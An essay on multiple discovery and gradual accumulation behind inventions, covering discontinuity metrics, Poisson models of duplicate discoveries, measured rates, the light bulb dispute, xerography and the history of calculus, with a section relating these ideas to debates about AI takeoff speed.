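# Multiple Discovery and Gradual Accumulation Behind Apparently Sudden Inventions

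## What it means for an invention to be sudden

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such cases don't fit well with how most people remember inventions, as one person's achievement on one date. They are part of the larger question of whether technology advances in leaps or by accumulating small steps. Sociologists took up that question in the 1920s, and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters returned to it about ninety years later.

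### The heroic view and its rival

The heroic theory of invention holds that great advances come from a few exceptional individuals, without whom they would have come much later or not at all. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) lists the familiar American examples: Thomas Edison and the light bulb, Bell and the telephone, the Wright brothers and the airplane, and Eli Whitney and the cotton gin. In Lemley's reading, patent law is based on the same theory. It denies patents for ideas that ordinary practitioners would find obvious because patents are meant to encourage the lone genius who can solve problems that have stumped the experts.

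A small group of American writers broke with this picture in the 1920s and 1930s. *The structure of invention* (2007) names Ogburn, Usher, Kaempffert and Gilfillan, who all described invention as combining existing technologies into new ones. On this view, if the parts exist and people want the whole, somebody will put them together. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who published a list of about 150 independent duplicates in 1922, gave the example of the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their question, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

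The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, whether a social need or the science itself led them to it. In a 1961 passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further, claiming that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons, discoveries that only one person or team is known to have made, need special explanation. This hypothesis is hard to test because rivals usually stop once somebody publishes, and nobody learns how close they were.

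Lemley offers some ordinary reasons why several people might arrive at the same invention at once. A new demand can lead many people to work on the same problem. A constraint can also lift. If batteries suddenly become much cheaper and last longer, for example, a number of inventors can make portable versions of devices that used to need a wall socket. Physics allows only certain solutions, and inventors who draw on the same published knowledge will tend to find the same ones. Where an invention takes many steps, the order of the steps fixes the timing, because each step is likely to come after the one before it, whereas a flash of genius could come in any year.

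None of this makes the individual irrelevant. Merton called the choice between heroes and circumstances a "false disjunction". In his account, other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them to do it. A genius therefore affects when a discovery happens, possibly by a lot, more than whether it happens. Merton also qualified the idea that discoveries are inevitable, though people who cite him tend to leave this out. Historians know who made a discovery but seldom how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If few enough people work on a problem, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

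Abbott Usher, an economic historian, also stood somewhere in between. He regarded the popular great-man theory as romantic nonsense, according to the encyclopedia entry *Usher, Abbott P*, but his own scheme still gave the individual a role. Someone recognizes a need, partial solutions accumulate, a person immersed in the problem combines them in an act of imagination, and a long period of "critical revision" follows. The act of imagination may well be sudden, but the stages before and after it are gradual.

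### Three claims that people run together

The case against the heroic theory contains three separate claims: that several people reached the invention independently, that it rests on a long accumulation of small improvements and findings, and that measured performance rose smoothly, with no leap at the moment of invention. Writers move easily between these claims. Lemley, for example, presents the rarity of solitary inventors and the idea that invention "is not a discontinuity, but an incremental step" as two parts of a single thought.

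Independence, accumulation and smoothness need different kinds of evidence. Dated notebooks and patent filings help show whether inventors worked independently. The work of precursors (people who supplied part of an invention without achieving the whole) helps show whether the invention built on earlier contributions. Judging whether progress was smooth requires a series of measurements, which nobody kept for most inventions.

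An invented example shows that multiple discovery, gradual accumulation and a jump in performance can vary independently. Suppose a salt-making coast records each year how many pounds of salt a worker gets from the pans in a day. A wreck scatters an unfamiliar mineral along the shore, and within a month two villages with no contact find that a pinch of it in the brine triples the yield. This is a multiple discovery with a jump in the figure but no preparation behind it. Suppose instead that one saltmaker inherits sixty years of family notebooks on heat and brine, which no outsider has seen, and finally builds the pan her grandfather was trying to make. The yield again triples, but this time after long accumulation and with a single inventor. Or suppose a newcomer stumbles on a way of heating the pans that owes nothing to earlier work. His first, clumsy version beats the old record by 2 percent,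 which is the trade's gain in an ordinary year, so the figure rises smoothly even though he had no rivals and no precursors.

Howells and Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), deny that Edison's lamp had any simultaneous rival. Lemley credits Sawyer and Man with the light bulb that Edison improved, but their lamp burned for only a few hours. After three decades of experiments by other people, Edison's invention led to a lamp that lasted a hundred times longer. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley maintained that the famous inventors made important but incremental contributions, building on the work of many others and often at about the same time as lesser-known inventors.

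The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both accept that three decades of earlier experiments count as accumulation. Whether the light bulb was a multiple discovery depends on how broadly one defines "the light bulb". Many people had made lamps with glowing filaments, but according to the critics, only Edison had what was needed to make one that lasted long enough to be worth buying. Although the lamp had many predecessors, a hundredfold gain in lifetime is hard to call incremental on that measure.

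### Measuring a jump

For the claim about performance there is a fairly simple yardstick. It comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working rules of a research group that studies past technology for clues about AI. A discontinuity, in this usage, is a single advance well beyond what the earlier trend predicted, and its size is a number of years, the amount of ordinary progress that arrived early:

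$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{observed progress} - \text{progress expected from the trend}}{\text{past progress per year}}$$

Suppose a metric was last measured at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine raises it to 800, a gain of 200. The earlier trend would have added only 10. The remaining 190 equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Because the formula subtracts the gain that the trend predicted, even a large jump can count as no discontinuity. If the metric had stayed at 600 for a century before jumping to 800, the trend would have predicted a gain of 200 over that time, and the discontinuity would be zero. People at the time would have called the machine a revolution, even though it only returned the metric to its earlier trend.

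AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large. A point needs at least two earlier readings to qualify, since otherwise there is no trend to break. The group calls a discontinuity robust if the past trend is clear enough that the jump plainly lies outside it, which a researcher judges by eye. The separate label is a sensible precaution, because when data are sparse or scattered, almost any new reading will miss a line drawn through the old ones.

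### How a jump can appear or vanish

How sudden an invention appears depends first on the metric. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight candidates, including the cotton a machine can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton a worker actually cleans in a day, the cost of a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, and the number of injured workers. A new gin need not change them all by the same amount. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends, lists Whitney's gin of 1793 as a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds cleaned per person per day, but the group tentatively doubts that it was a large jump in cost. The difference is greater for nuclear weapons, which represented roughly seven thousand years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive but, on weak evidence, no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

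Both answers are valid, since a bomber crew cares about weight and a treasury cares about cost. But someone who picks the metric afterward can nearly always find one that shows a jump. The methodology page gives the deliberately silly example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest grocer.

The size of a jump also depends on the starting date chosen for the earlier trend. Suppose the metric that went from 600 to 800 in five years had been at 500 fifty years before it reached 600, and at 560 ten years before. Measured over the whole fifty years, the old pace was 2 a year and the jump is worth 95 years of progress. Measured over the last ten, the pace was 4 a year, the trend would have added 20, and the jump is worth only (200 − 20) / 4 = 45 years. Both baselines are defensible, though someone who thinks the field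 had recently entered a faster phase will prefer the shorter one. AI Impacts calculates the past rate from only the first and last readings of the period it selects, so the result depends heavily on that selection.

The shape of the trend can matter even more. A metric that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 64 after sixty years and 128 after seventy. The last reading fits an exponential trend exactly. Measured against a straight line from 1 to 64, which climbs 1.05 a year, the same reading is a jump of about 51 years of progress, even though the metric kept doubling at the same rate.

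How sudden an advance looks depends on the trend it is measured against. AI Impacts examined the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, as a candidate for a break in the trend of ship size. The ship was around 400 years ahead of its time if one expects exponential growth, but only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size, on a hyperbolic curve, where the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Land speed records show the same effect on a smaller scale. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the data, but four were between 12 and 25 years ahead when the history was split into several lines. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow some other curve, leans toward exponential when in doubt, and accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprises in a row. These rules keep the researchers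 from choosing a curve to get the answer they want, but they can't show that the chosen curve matches the real underlying trend.

### Why people arguing about AI care

When AI improves gradually, its developers can learn something about the next system from the current one and correct mistakes in time, but if ability jumps, the last system before the jump may offer little guidance about the first one after it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company's expectations changed. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in one discontinuous moment, and in keeping with that view it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which it releases partly to learn from them. OpenAI's *Safety and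 alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed failures that its earlier tests had missed, so it paused access and built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. Because these failures were new to the testers, the episode is better evidence that cautious early use is valuable than that progress is smooth.

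A continuous change can still be fast. The argument is usually about how fast and how smooth AI takeoff will be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away. In the model it describes, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI makes no single leap but still goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but fast.

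A common definition of "slow takeoff" uses world output, which must double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This metric can also make gradual progress look sudden. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could advance step by step for years while remaining a small part of the economy, then show up in the output figures all at once.

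It is fair to ask anyone who predicts continuous progress what it will be continuous in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of a sudden and catastrophic takeoff, asked OpenAI this in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does answer the question. It assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could surge, and capabilities could jump from one year to the next while still rising smoothly with effort.

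The historical record is therefore a less direct guide than it looks. The DeepMind paper cites the rarity of large jumps in past technology as support for its assumption, but AI Impacts measured those jumps in years. Measuring progress against time and measuring it against inputs give similar results when money and effort grow steadily, but different results when they surge.

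## How often discoveries are made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by Ogburn and Thomas, lists 148 multiples. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber had collected 264 by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Simonton had 579 by 1979. Of Merton and Barber's cases, 179 were doublets (two independent discoverers), 51 were triplets and 34 involved four or more discoverers.

All three lists depend on historians of science. In *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Bikard (2013) examined how the compilers worked. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from the standard histories and followed the majority where historians disagreed. Simonton accepted any case that one source mentioned and no other source contradicted, then checked the results on a shorter list with two sources per case. Merton and Barber never published their list, and Bikard found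 no detailed account of their method.

These compilers looked only for multiples, and their lists show that multiples happen. Working out how common they are also requires the number of singletons, which nobody had counted.

Merton's claim that singletons are the exception therefore had to rest on other arguments. One, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other people made them again. Another was that scientists constantly worry about being beaten to a discovery, which suggests that they have rivals even when no rival publishes. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton also noticed that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and the editorial writers of the London *Times* had all come upon it.

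The Cavendish case is good evidence because it comes close to an experiment in which the first discovery stays hidden. But it covers only one man's work, and a scientist's fear of a rival may be unfounded. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's own name for the claim, "the apparently incorrigible hypothesis", which fits because the claim is hard to test.

### The chance model

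In the 1960s the historian of science Derek Price proposed a model of how chance could produce large numbers of multiple discoveries. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree. The apples represent possible discoveries and the people represent researchers.

Take any one apple. Each person misses it with probability 999/1000, so the chance that everybody misses it is (999/1000) multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.368. Some 368 apples therefore stay on the tree. The number of hands that land on an apple follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent rare events:

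$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

Here n is the number of people who make a given discovery, and λ is the average of n across all possible discoveries, which is 1 in Price's orchard. The formula predicts that 37% of possible discoveries are missed, 37% are made once and 26% are made more than once. The table compares these predictions with Merton and Barber's list.

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's list |
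|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

Price judged the two consistent. The way the numbers fall from one row to the next supports the model. The totals for two or more agree exactly, at 264, but this is not evidence for the model, because nobody knows how many discoveries were ripe and a tree of 2,000 apples would have given a different total.

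Simonton called possible discoveries that nobody makes "nulltons" and used them to argue against the claim that discoveries are inevitable. In a Poisson model where each possible discovery is made once on average, more than a quarter are made at least twice and more than a third are never made. We should therefore expect a long list of multiples even if any particular discovery had a good chance of being missed. For a discovery to be 99% certain, the average number of times it is made, λ, would have to be about 4.6. Then 94% of possible discoveries would be multiples and only 5% would be singletons, made exactly once. Inevitable discoveries would therefore include very few singletons, but lists of multiples can't show whether this is the case because they don't record singletons.

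In the same orchard, 368 of the 632 apples picked are each picked by one person, so most discoveries are singletons. But those apples account for only 368 of the 1,000 pickers, and the other 632 share an apple with someone else. Since most discoverers are involved in multiples, scientists who judge from their own experience and that of their colleagues will tend to overestimate how common multiples are.

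Simonton concluded that chance mattered more than social conditions. That seems too strong, because social conditions affect λ, which the model leaves open. λ depends on how many people are looking and how many discoveries existing knowledge has made ripe. With 3,000 pickers instead of 1,000, only about 50 apples would stay on the tree. Merton made a similar argument in 1963 against funders who wanted to stamp out "wasteful duplication", saying that a hard problem may go unsolved unless several teams work on it.

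The model ignores the fact that real researchers can see which problems look promising, and that they usually stop working on a problem when they hear it has been solved. The first of these omissions may explain the last row of the table, where the list has eleven cases with six or more discoverers and the model predicts about one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar long tail of discoveries with many discoverers in four sets of data, including Merton's list, Simonton's list and a databank of protein structures.

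Li and colleagues' fourth set is the weakest. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work and treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as one multiple. They identified these papers with the disruption index, a score from −1 to 1 that is high when later authors cite a paper without citing its references. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that the score fails when simultaneous discoverers cite each other. In November 1974, two physics teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson. Their papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 if they had not cited each other. Li and colleagues kept only papers that scored above 0.2, so they would have excluded both J/ψ papers, which are one of the clearest multiples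 in modern physics.

The long tail in the other three sets doesn't depend on that score. It doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim of inevitability, because these data also leave out everything that nobody found. More likely, λ varies a great deal. A few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any, so discovery may be close to certain only for those few.

### What counts as the same discovery

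The economist Jacob Schmookler raised a different objection to the lists in 1966. He thought Ogburn and Thomas had confused a type of invention with the individual inventions of that type. For example, Joseph Henry, Samuel Morse, Cooke and Wheatstone, and Carl August von Steinheil made different electric telegraphs.

It can also be hard to tell whether several people discovered the same idea. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn asked why so many of the experiments and concepts behind the conservation of energy came within reach between 1830 and 1850. Kuhn named three causes: new processes that converted one form of energy into another, the period's concern with engines, and a philosophy of nature that looked for unity among natural forces. Kuhn's account suggests that the parts of the theory appeared together more than the finished theory did. Yehuda Elkana went further and argued that the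 supposed co-discoverers had worked on different problems and reached different answers, which look identical only in hindsight.

Don Patinkin reached a similar verdict on John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*. Economists in Poland and Stockholm had anticipated parts of it, but those parts were seldom their central message. Patinkin proposed asking whether each alleged co-discoverer "really meant it". This test is sensible and would considerably shorten the lists of multiple discoveries, but it requires a close reading of each author.

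Merton noted that even mathematicians argue over whether two results are the same, and he asked how much two discoveries must overlap to count as one. His best answer was to trust researchers who report that somebody else got there first. Science rewards originality, so they have no reason to make it up.

The number of independent discoveries can depend heavily on how strictly one defines independence. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys the mathematics of systems near a tipping point, related versions of which appeared in fields from neuroscience to traffic engineering. Between six and twelve fields arrived at it independently, depending on the definition.

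Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different objection in 1983. They saw multiples as failures of communication, since no scientist wants to duplicate someone else's work. As news travels faster, multiples should become rarer, and those that remain should fall closer together in time. If they are right, a high rate of duplication in an earlier century may be due as much to slow communication as to the discoveries being ready to be made.

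### The light bulb as a test

Mark Lemley used the old lists of multiple discoveries in an argument about patents. He argues that two or more teams reach almost every significant new technology at about the same time, and that this is as true of pioneering inventions as of minor ones. By his account, Watt, Bell and the Wrights all had rivals, and eight men have some claim to the steamboat. If patents exist to reward what others could not have invented, the patent office should refuse patents on most important inventions. Lemley suggests justifying patents instead as prizes in a race, since the fear of losing may make everybody work faster.

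Lemley also notes that between 90% and 98% of modern patent suits target people who came up with the invention independently, not people who copied it. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in the summary of their reply for IPWatchdog, instead cite patent interferences, the extremely rare proceedings that the US patent office held when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from roughly the same period.

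The two figures are compatible. An interference occurs only when two people apply for a patent on the same thing at nearly the same time, whereas the defendant in a lawsuit may have had the idea years later and never applied. Lawsuits also concentrate on patents worth fighting over. The high figure describes how people come to infringe valuable patents, and the low one describes how often, among all patents, people apply for the same thing at nearly the same time. Neither measures how often pioneering inventions are made more than once.

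The light bulb is the most disputed of the individual cases. Lemley claims that Edison merely put a better filament, made of bamboo, into Sawyer and Man's lamp. Howells and Katznelson also cite the court record against this claim. In 1889 a court ruled for Edison and held the Sawyer and Man patent invalid, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1895. Lemley cites the Supreme Court case without reporting who won.

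This is a fair criticism of Lemley's scholarship, but a court that strikes down a patent decides a legal question, not the historical question of who else was making lamps that worked. Sawyer and Man also weren't the only candidates. Clancy's list of claimants includes Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia.

The thirty years of failed experiments before Edison can support either side. Several capable people tried and failed to make a durable lamp, so the chance of success in any given year must have been low, which favors the critics. But they may all have lacked something they needed, such as a pump that could produce a good enough vacuum. In that case, everyone's odds improved shortly before Edison succeeded, which favors Lemley's view. The dispute over who should be called the inventor doesn't settle which explanation is right.

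### Measured rates

To find multiples without relying on historians, Bikard looked at how scientists give credit. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to cite both papers side by side in one parenthesis. Bikard took 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals and had a program examine about 17 million pairs of papers that these articles cited together. A pair counted as twins if the papers were published no more than a calendar year apart, shared no author, were usually cited by the same articles, and regularly appeared side by side in those citations. Bikard found 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams.

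Bikard's test is strict because it required at least half of the citing papers to name both members of a pair. Four teams share the credit for finding the opiate receptor, the case that suggested the method, but 269 of the 510 papers citing their work mentioned only one team. That discovery would probably have failed the test. A list built this way should contain few false twins, but it will miss many real ones.

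Bikard mainly wanted the twin discoveries in order to compare the teams that made them. In 39 cases, a university team and a company team had made the same discovery, and the company teams went on to produce more than three times as many inventions from these discoveries as the university teams did. So who makes a discovery can still affect what comes of it, even when another team makes it too.

Kim and colleagues searched physics papers for pairs that later researchers used in nearly the same way, then checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand. In 34, the authors acknowledged an independent counterpart, but another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several publications. Without the manual check, these 30 would have made up nearly half of the apparent multiple discoveries.

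For rates, as opposed to lists, one needs a population to count. Clancy's review brings together several attempts:

- Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in 1966. Of those who answered, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance per project comes to about 2.5%.
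- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent team.
- Deryc Painter and colleagues followed 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 5.6% of cases, although some of these pairs may share an author.
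- The later version of Bikard's dataset, which Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, made public, has 10,927 pairs out of some 29 million biomedical papers. This suggests a far lower rate, but most of those papers could never have passed the test.

Hagstrom's two figures are consistent because a small risk on each project adds up over a career. A scientist with a 2.5% chance of being beaten on each project has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once in forty projects.

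The protein study deserves the most weight. Structural biologists deposit a finished model in a shared databank, usually in confidence, before they publish, so even a team that loses the race leaves a record. This avoids much of the trouble with historical lists. Teams that gave up earlier are still missing from the data, and Hill and Stein count work on closely related proteins as the same discovery, so the figure could be too high or too low. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor for multiples to be the norm in this field.

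Clancy then asks what such rates imply for a discovery whose author drops it. If the probability that someone else makes it in any given year is p, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰. That is 54% to 67% for p of 2% to 3%, but only 12% for p of 10%. The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but it might well rise as a field develops or fall as people move on.

The higher rate may be realistic for important work. Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most promising, given what scientists could know beforehand, attracted far more teams. The most popular group of proteins in their data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that more than one team had solved also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17. So the historians' lists may be right about the famous discoveries that fill them but a poor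 guide to discovery in general. Clancy compares discovery to a tree whose trunk would have grown much the same in any case, but whose branches and twigs could have ended up elsewhere.

### Late inventions and singletons

People can only race to make a discovery if they see beforehand that it will matter. Clancy expects ideas to be most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people look for them and one researcher giving up may delay the discovery by decades.

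The Cold War gives some idea of how long a gap can last. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and each side developed subjects that the other neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. In about 1990 he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. People could have found the answer throughout those twenty years, but no American had. However, Clancy notes that the total number of American mathematics papers, and the citations to them, changed little once the isolation ended. The biggest ideas may have crossed the border earlier, or both sides may have found them.

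S. C. Gilfillan calculated in 1935 that, for the inventions he studied, an average of 176 years separated the first idea from the first working machine or patent. Much of such a delay is easy to explain, because people can imagine a flying machine long before anyone can build a light engine. Delays are more puzzling when the parts already exist. Travelers had owned both suitcases and wheels for generations when Bernard Sadow patented a rolling suitcase in the United States in 1972. A few people had put wheels on luggage before then, but the idea hadn't caught on, perhaps because there wasn't yet enough demand.

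Xerography, the dry copying process behind the photocopier, is a better candidate for both a late invention and a true singleton. Chester Carlson made the first copy in New York in 1938. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century or earlier that static electricity attracts powder and that some materials conduct electricity only when light falls on them. Carlson used both effects. He charged a coated plate, let light drain the charge from the bright parts of the image, and dusted the rest with powder that could then stick to paper.

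Carlson's invention came from a deliberate search, although Lemley suggests that singletons often come from an accident or a failed experiment. Carlson worked with patents, was tired of the trouble it took to copy them, and looked for a better method in the library. Historians know of no one else who was developing the same process at the time. A rival might have turned up later if Carlson had never published, but there is little sign that one was close. More than twenty companies turned the invention down between 1939 and 1944, and the first convenient office copier based on it did not go on sale until 1959.

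## Calculus: Newton, Leibniz and their predecessors

Calculus is the mathematics of continuously changing quantities. It grew out of two problems about curves, finding the area under a curve and finding its tangent at a given point, which is the straight line that touches the curve there and has the same slope. Both problems matter well beyond geometry, for example in the study of motion. The slope of a graph of distance against time is the speed, and the area under a graph of speed against time is the distance covered.

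Isaac Newton found a general method for both problems in 1665–66, and Gottfried Leibniz found one in 1675. Their priority dispute is probably the most famous in science, and it is unusually well documented because many of both men's working papers survive.

### What earlier mathematicians could do

In the third century BC, Archimedes proved that the area enclosed by a parabola and a straight line is four-thirds that of a triangle with the same base and height. Around 1400, Madhava, who founded the Kerala school in southern India, found infinite series for the sine, cosine and arctangent. Newton wrote down series for the same functions in 1669. He probably found them independently, since historians have no good evidence that Madhava's work reached Europe.

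Bonaventura Cavalieri in Italy published a method in 1635 that treated an area as a stack of parallel lines. Pierre de Fermat in France worked out tangents in the 1630s, and John Wallis at Oxford found areas by adding up infinite series in 1656. Baron's *The origins of the infinitesimal calculus* (1987) covers Newton and Leibniz only in its seventh chapter, the epilogue.

Fermat's method is easiest to follow on the parabola y = x². Katz, Schaps and Shnider (2012) reconstruct his steps in *Almost equal*, given here in simplified notation. The tangent at a point (x, y) on the curve, extended downward, crosses the vertical axis below the curve. If a is the vertical distance from this crossing up to the level of the point, then finding a determines the tangent.

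Now slide down the tangent until the height has dropped by a small amount e, and call the new distance from the axis p. By similar triangles, x/p = a/(a − e). The new point is slightly outside the curve, but Fermat treats it as if it were on the curve, where p² would equal y − e. This gives

$$\frac{a^2}{(a-e)^2} \approx \frac{y}{y-e}$$

Multiplying out gives a²y − a²e ≈ a²y − 2aey + e²y. The a²y terms cancel, and dividing the rest by −e leaves a² ≈ 2ay − ey. Fermat then drops the term that still contains e, so a = 2y. The tangent rises by 2y, or 2x², over a horizontal distance of x, so its slope is 2x. At the point (3, 9), the slope is 6.

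Fermat called the relation written here as ≈ "adequality", and scholars disagree about what he meant by it. Some think he meant ordinary equality and was doing pure algebra. *Fermat's dilemma* (2018) argues that he meant approximate equality and points to letters in which he mentioned inequalities. The letters make this the more natural reading. Either way, Fermat divided by e and then discarded it, a step mathematicians could not properly justify for another two centuries.

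To find the area under the same parabola, Wallis compared its heights at equal steps (0, 1, 4, 9 and so on) with the same number of lines as tall as the last one:

$$\frac{0+1}{1+1}=\frac13+\frac16, \qquad \frac{0+1+4}{4+4+4}=\frac13+\frac1{12}, \qquad \frac{0+1+4+9}{9+9+9+9}=\frac13+\frac1{18}$$

With n steps, the excess over a third is 1/(6n), which approaches zero as n grows. The area under the parabola is therefore a third of the surrounding rectangle, which is x wide and x² high, so the area is x³/3. Wallis assumed the pattern continued without proving it.

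Fermat's calculation does not help with doing Wallis's, but a theorem connects the two. The Scottish mathematician James Gregory published a proof in 1668, and Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor as professor of mathematics at Cambridge, published another in 1670. If the height of a second curve at each point equals the area under the first curve up to that point, then the slope of the second curve equals the height of the first. For the parabola y = x², the second curve is y = x³/3. At x = 3, the slope of the second curve and the height of the parabola are both 9.

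Moving a little to the right adds a thin strip to the area, and the strip is about as tall as the curve, so the area grows faster where the curve is taller. Nauenberg (2011), in *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus*, shows that Barrow's main proof did not need infinitely small quantities. Barrow compared each strip with a rectangle to show that his proposed tangent stayed on one side of the area curve, touching it at a single point.

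### What Newton and Leibniz added

Newton and Leibniz made this theorem a practical tool. Guicciardini (2016), in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*, says that their innovation was to use it immediately to make areas easier to calculate. Finding slopes is a routine procedure, but finding areas by summing, as Wallis did, takes ingenuity for each new curve. Newton therefore calculated the slopes of many curves, listed them in tables, and read the tables backward. Since x³/3 has slope x², the area under x² must be x³/3, and no summing is needed.

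The second addition was generality. René Descartes had limited his geometry to curves with polynomial equations, which left out the cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. Newton's tract of October 1666, as transcribed by the Newton Project, an online edition of his papers, gives a rule for equations that contain fractions, roots or a quantity known only as the area or length of another curve. The user replaces such a quantity with one letter and its rate of change with another, works out that rate separately, and puts the results back into the equation.

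Newton had also found the binomial theorem in the winter of 1664–65 by extending a table of known coefficients to fractional and negative powers. This let him rewrite many difficult curves as infinite sums of simple powers. For example, 1/(1 + x) becomes 1 − x + x² − x³ and so on. The area under each term is easy to find, and adding these areas gives x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 and so on, a series for the logarithm of 1 + x.

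Newton thought of a curve as the path of a moving point. Its coordinates x and y are "fluents", or flowing quantities, and their speeds are "fluxions", which he later wrote as ẋ and ẏ. In a tiny moment of time o, x grows by ẋo and y by ẏo. For the parabola,

$$y + \dot{y}o = (x + \dot{x}o)^2 = x^2 + 2x\dot{x}o + \dot{x}^2o^2$$

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves ẏ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o. As o vanishes, the last term disappears, so the slope ẏ/ẋ is 2x. For areas, *De analysi*, a short treatise Newton wrote in 1669, begins with a general rule quoted by Osada (2021). If y = ax^(m/n), the area is

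$$\frac{na}{m+n}\,x^{(m+n)/n}$$

With a = 1, m = 2 and n = 1, this again gives x³/3.

Leibniz started from sequences of numbers. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 have the differences 1, 3, 5 and 7, and adding up the differences brings back 16. Differences and sums therefore undo each other. Leibniz applied the same idea to a curve made of tiny straight pieces, whose differences give the tangent and whose sums give the area. He wrote dx for a tiny difference in x and ∫, a long S, for a sum. For the parabola y = x², dy = (x + dx)² − x² = 2x dx + (dx)². Since (dx)² is negligible next to 2x dx, dy/dx = 2x. Since d(x³/3) = x² dx, it follows that ∫x² dx = x³/3.

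Leibniz valued this notation because people could use it almost mechanically. To differentiate a product of two quantities, for example, they only have to apply d(xy) = x dy + y dx, without drawing a diagram or making a new argument about small triangles.

### From the notebooks to print

The dates below come mainly from the chronology in Hall (1980), *Philosophers at War*, a history of the dispute.

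| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1664–66 | Newton develops the binomial theorem, the method of fluxions and the use of the inverse relation |
| July 1669 | Barrow sends *De analysi* to John Collins, a London mathematical go-between |
| 1671 | Newton finishes a much longer treatise on series and fluxions |
| Early 1673 | Leibniz visits London and acquires Barrow's lectures |
| October–November 1675 | Leibniz, in Paris, develops his notation and rules |
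| June 1676 | Newton writes his first letter to Leibniz |
| October 1676 | Leibniz visits London again; Newton writes his second letter |
| June 1677 | Leibniz replies with an outline of his differential method |
| 1684 and 1686 | Leibniz publishes his differential calculus, then his integral calculus |
| 1704 | Newton publishes a treatise on fluxions with his *Opticks* |

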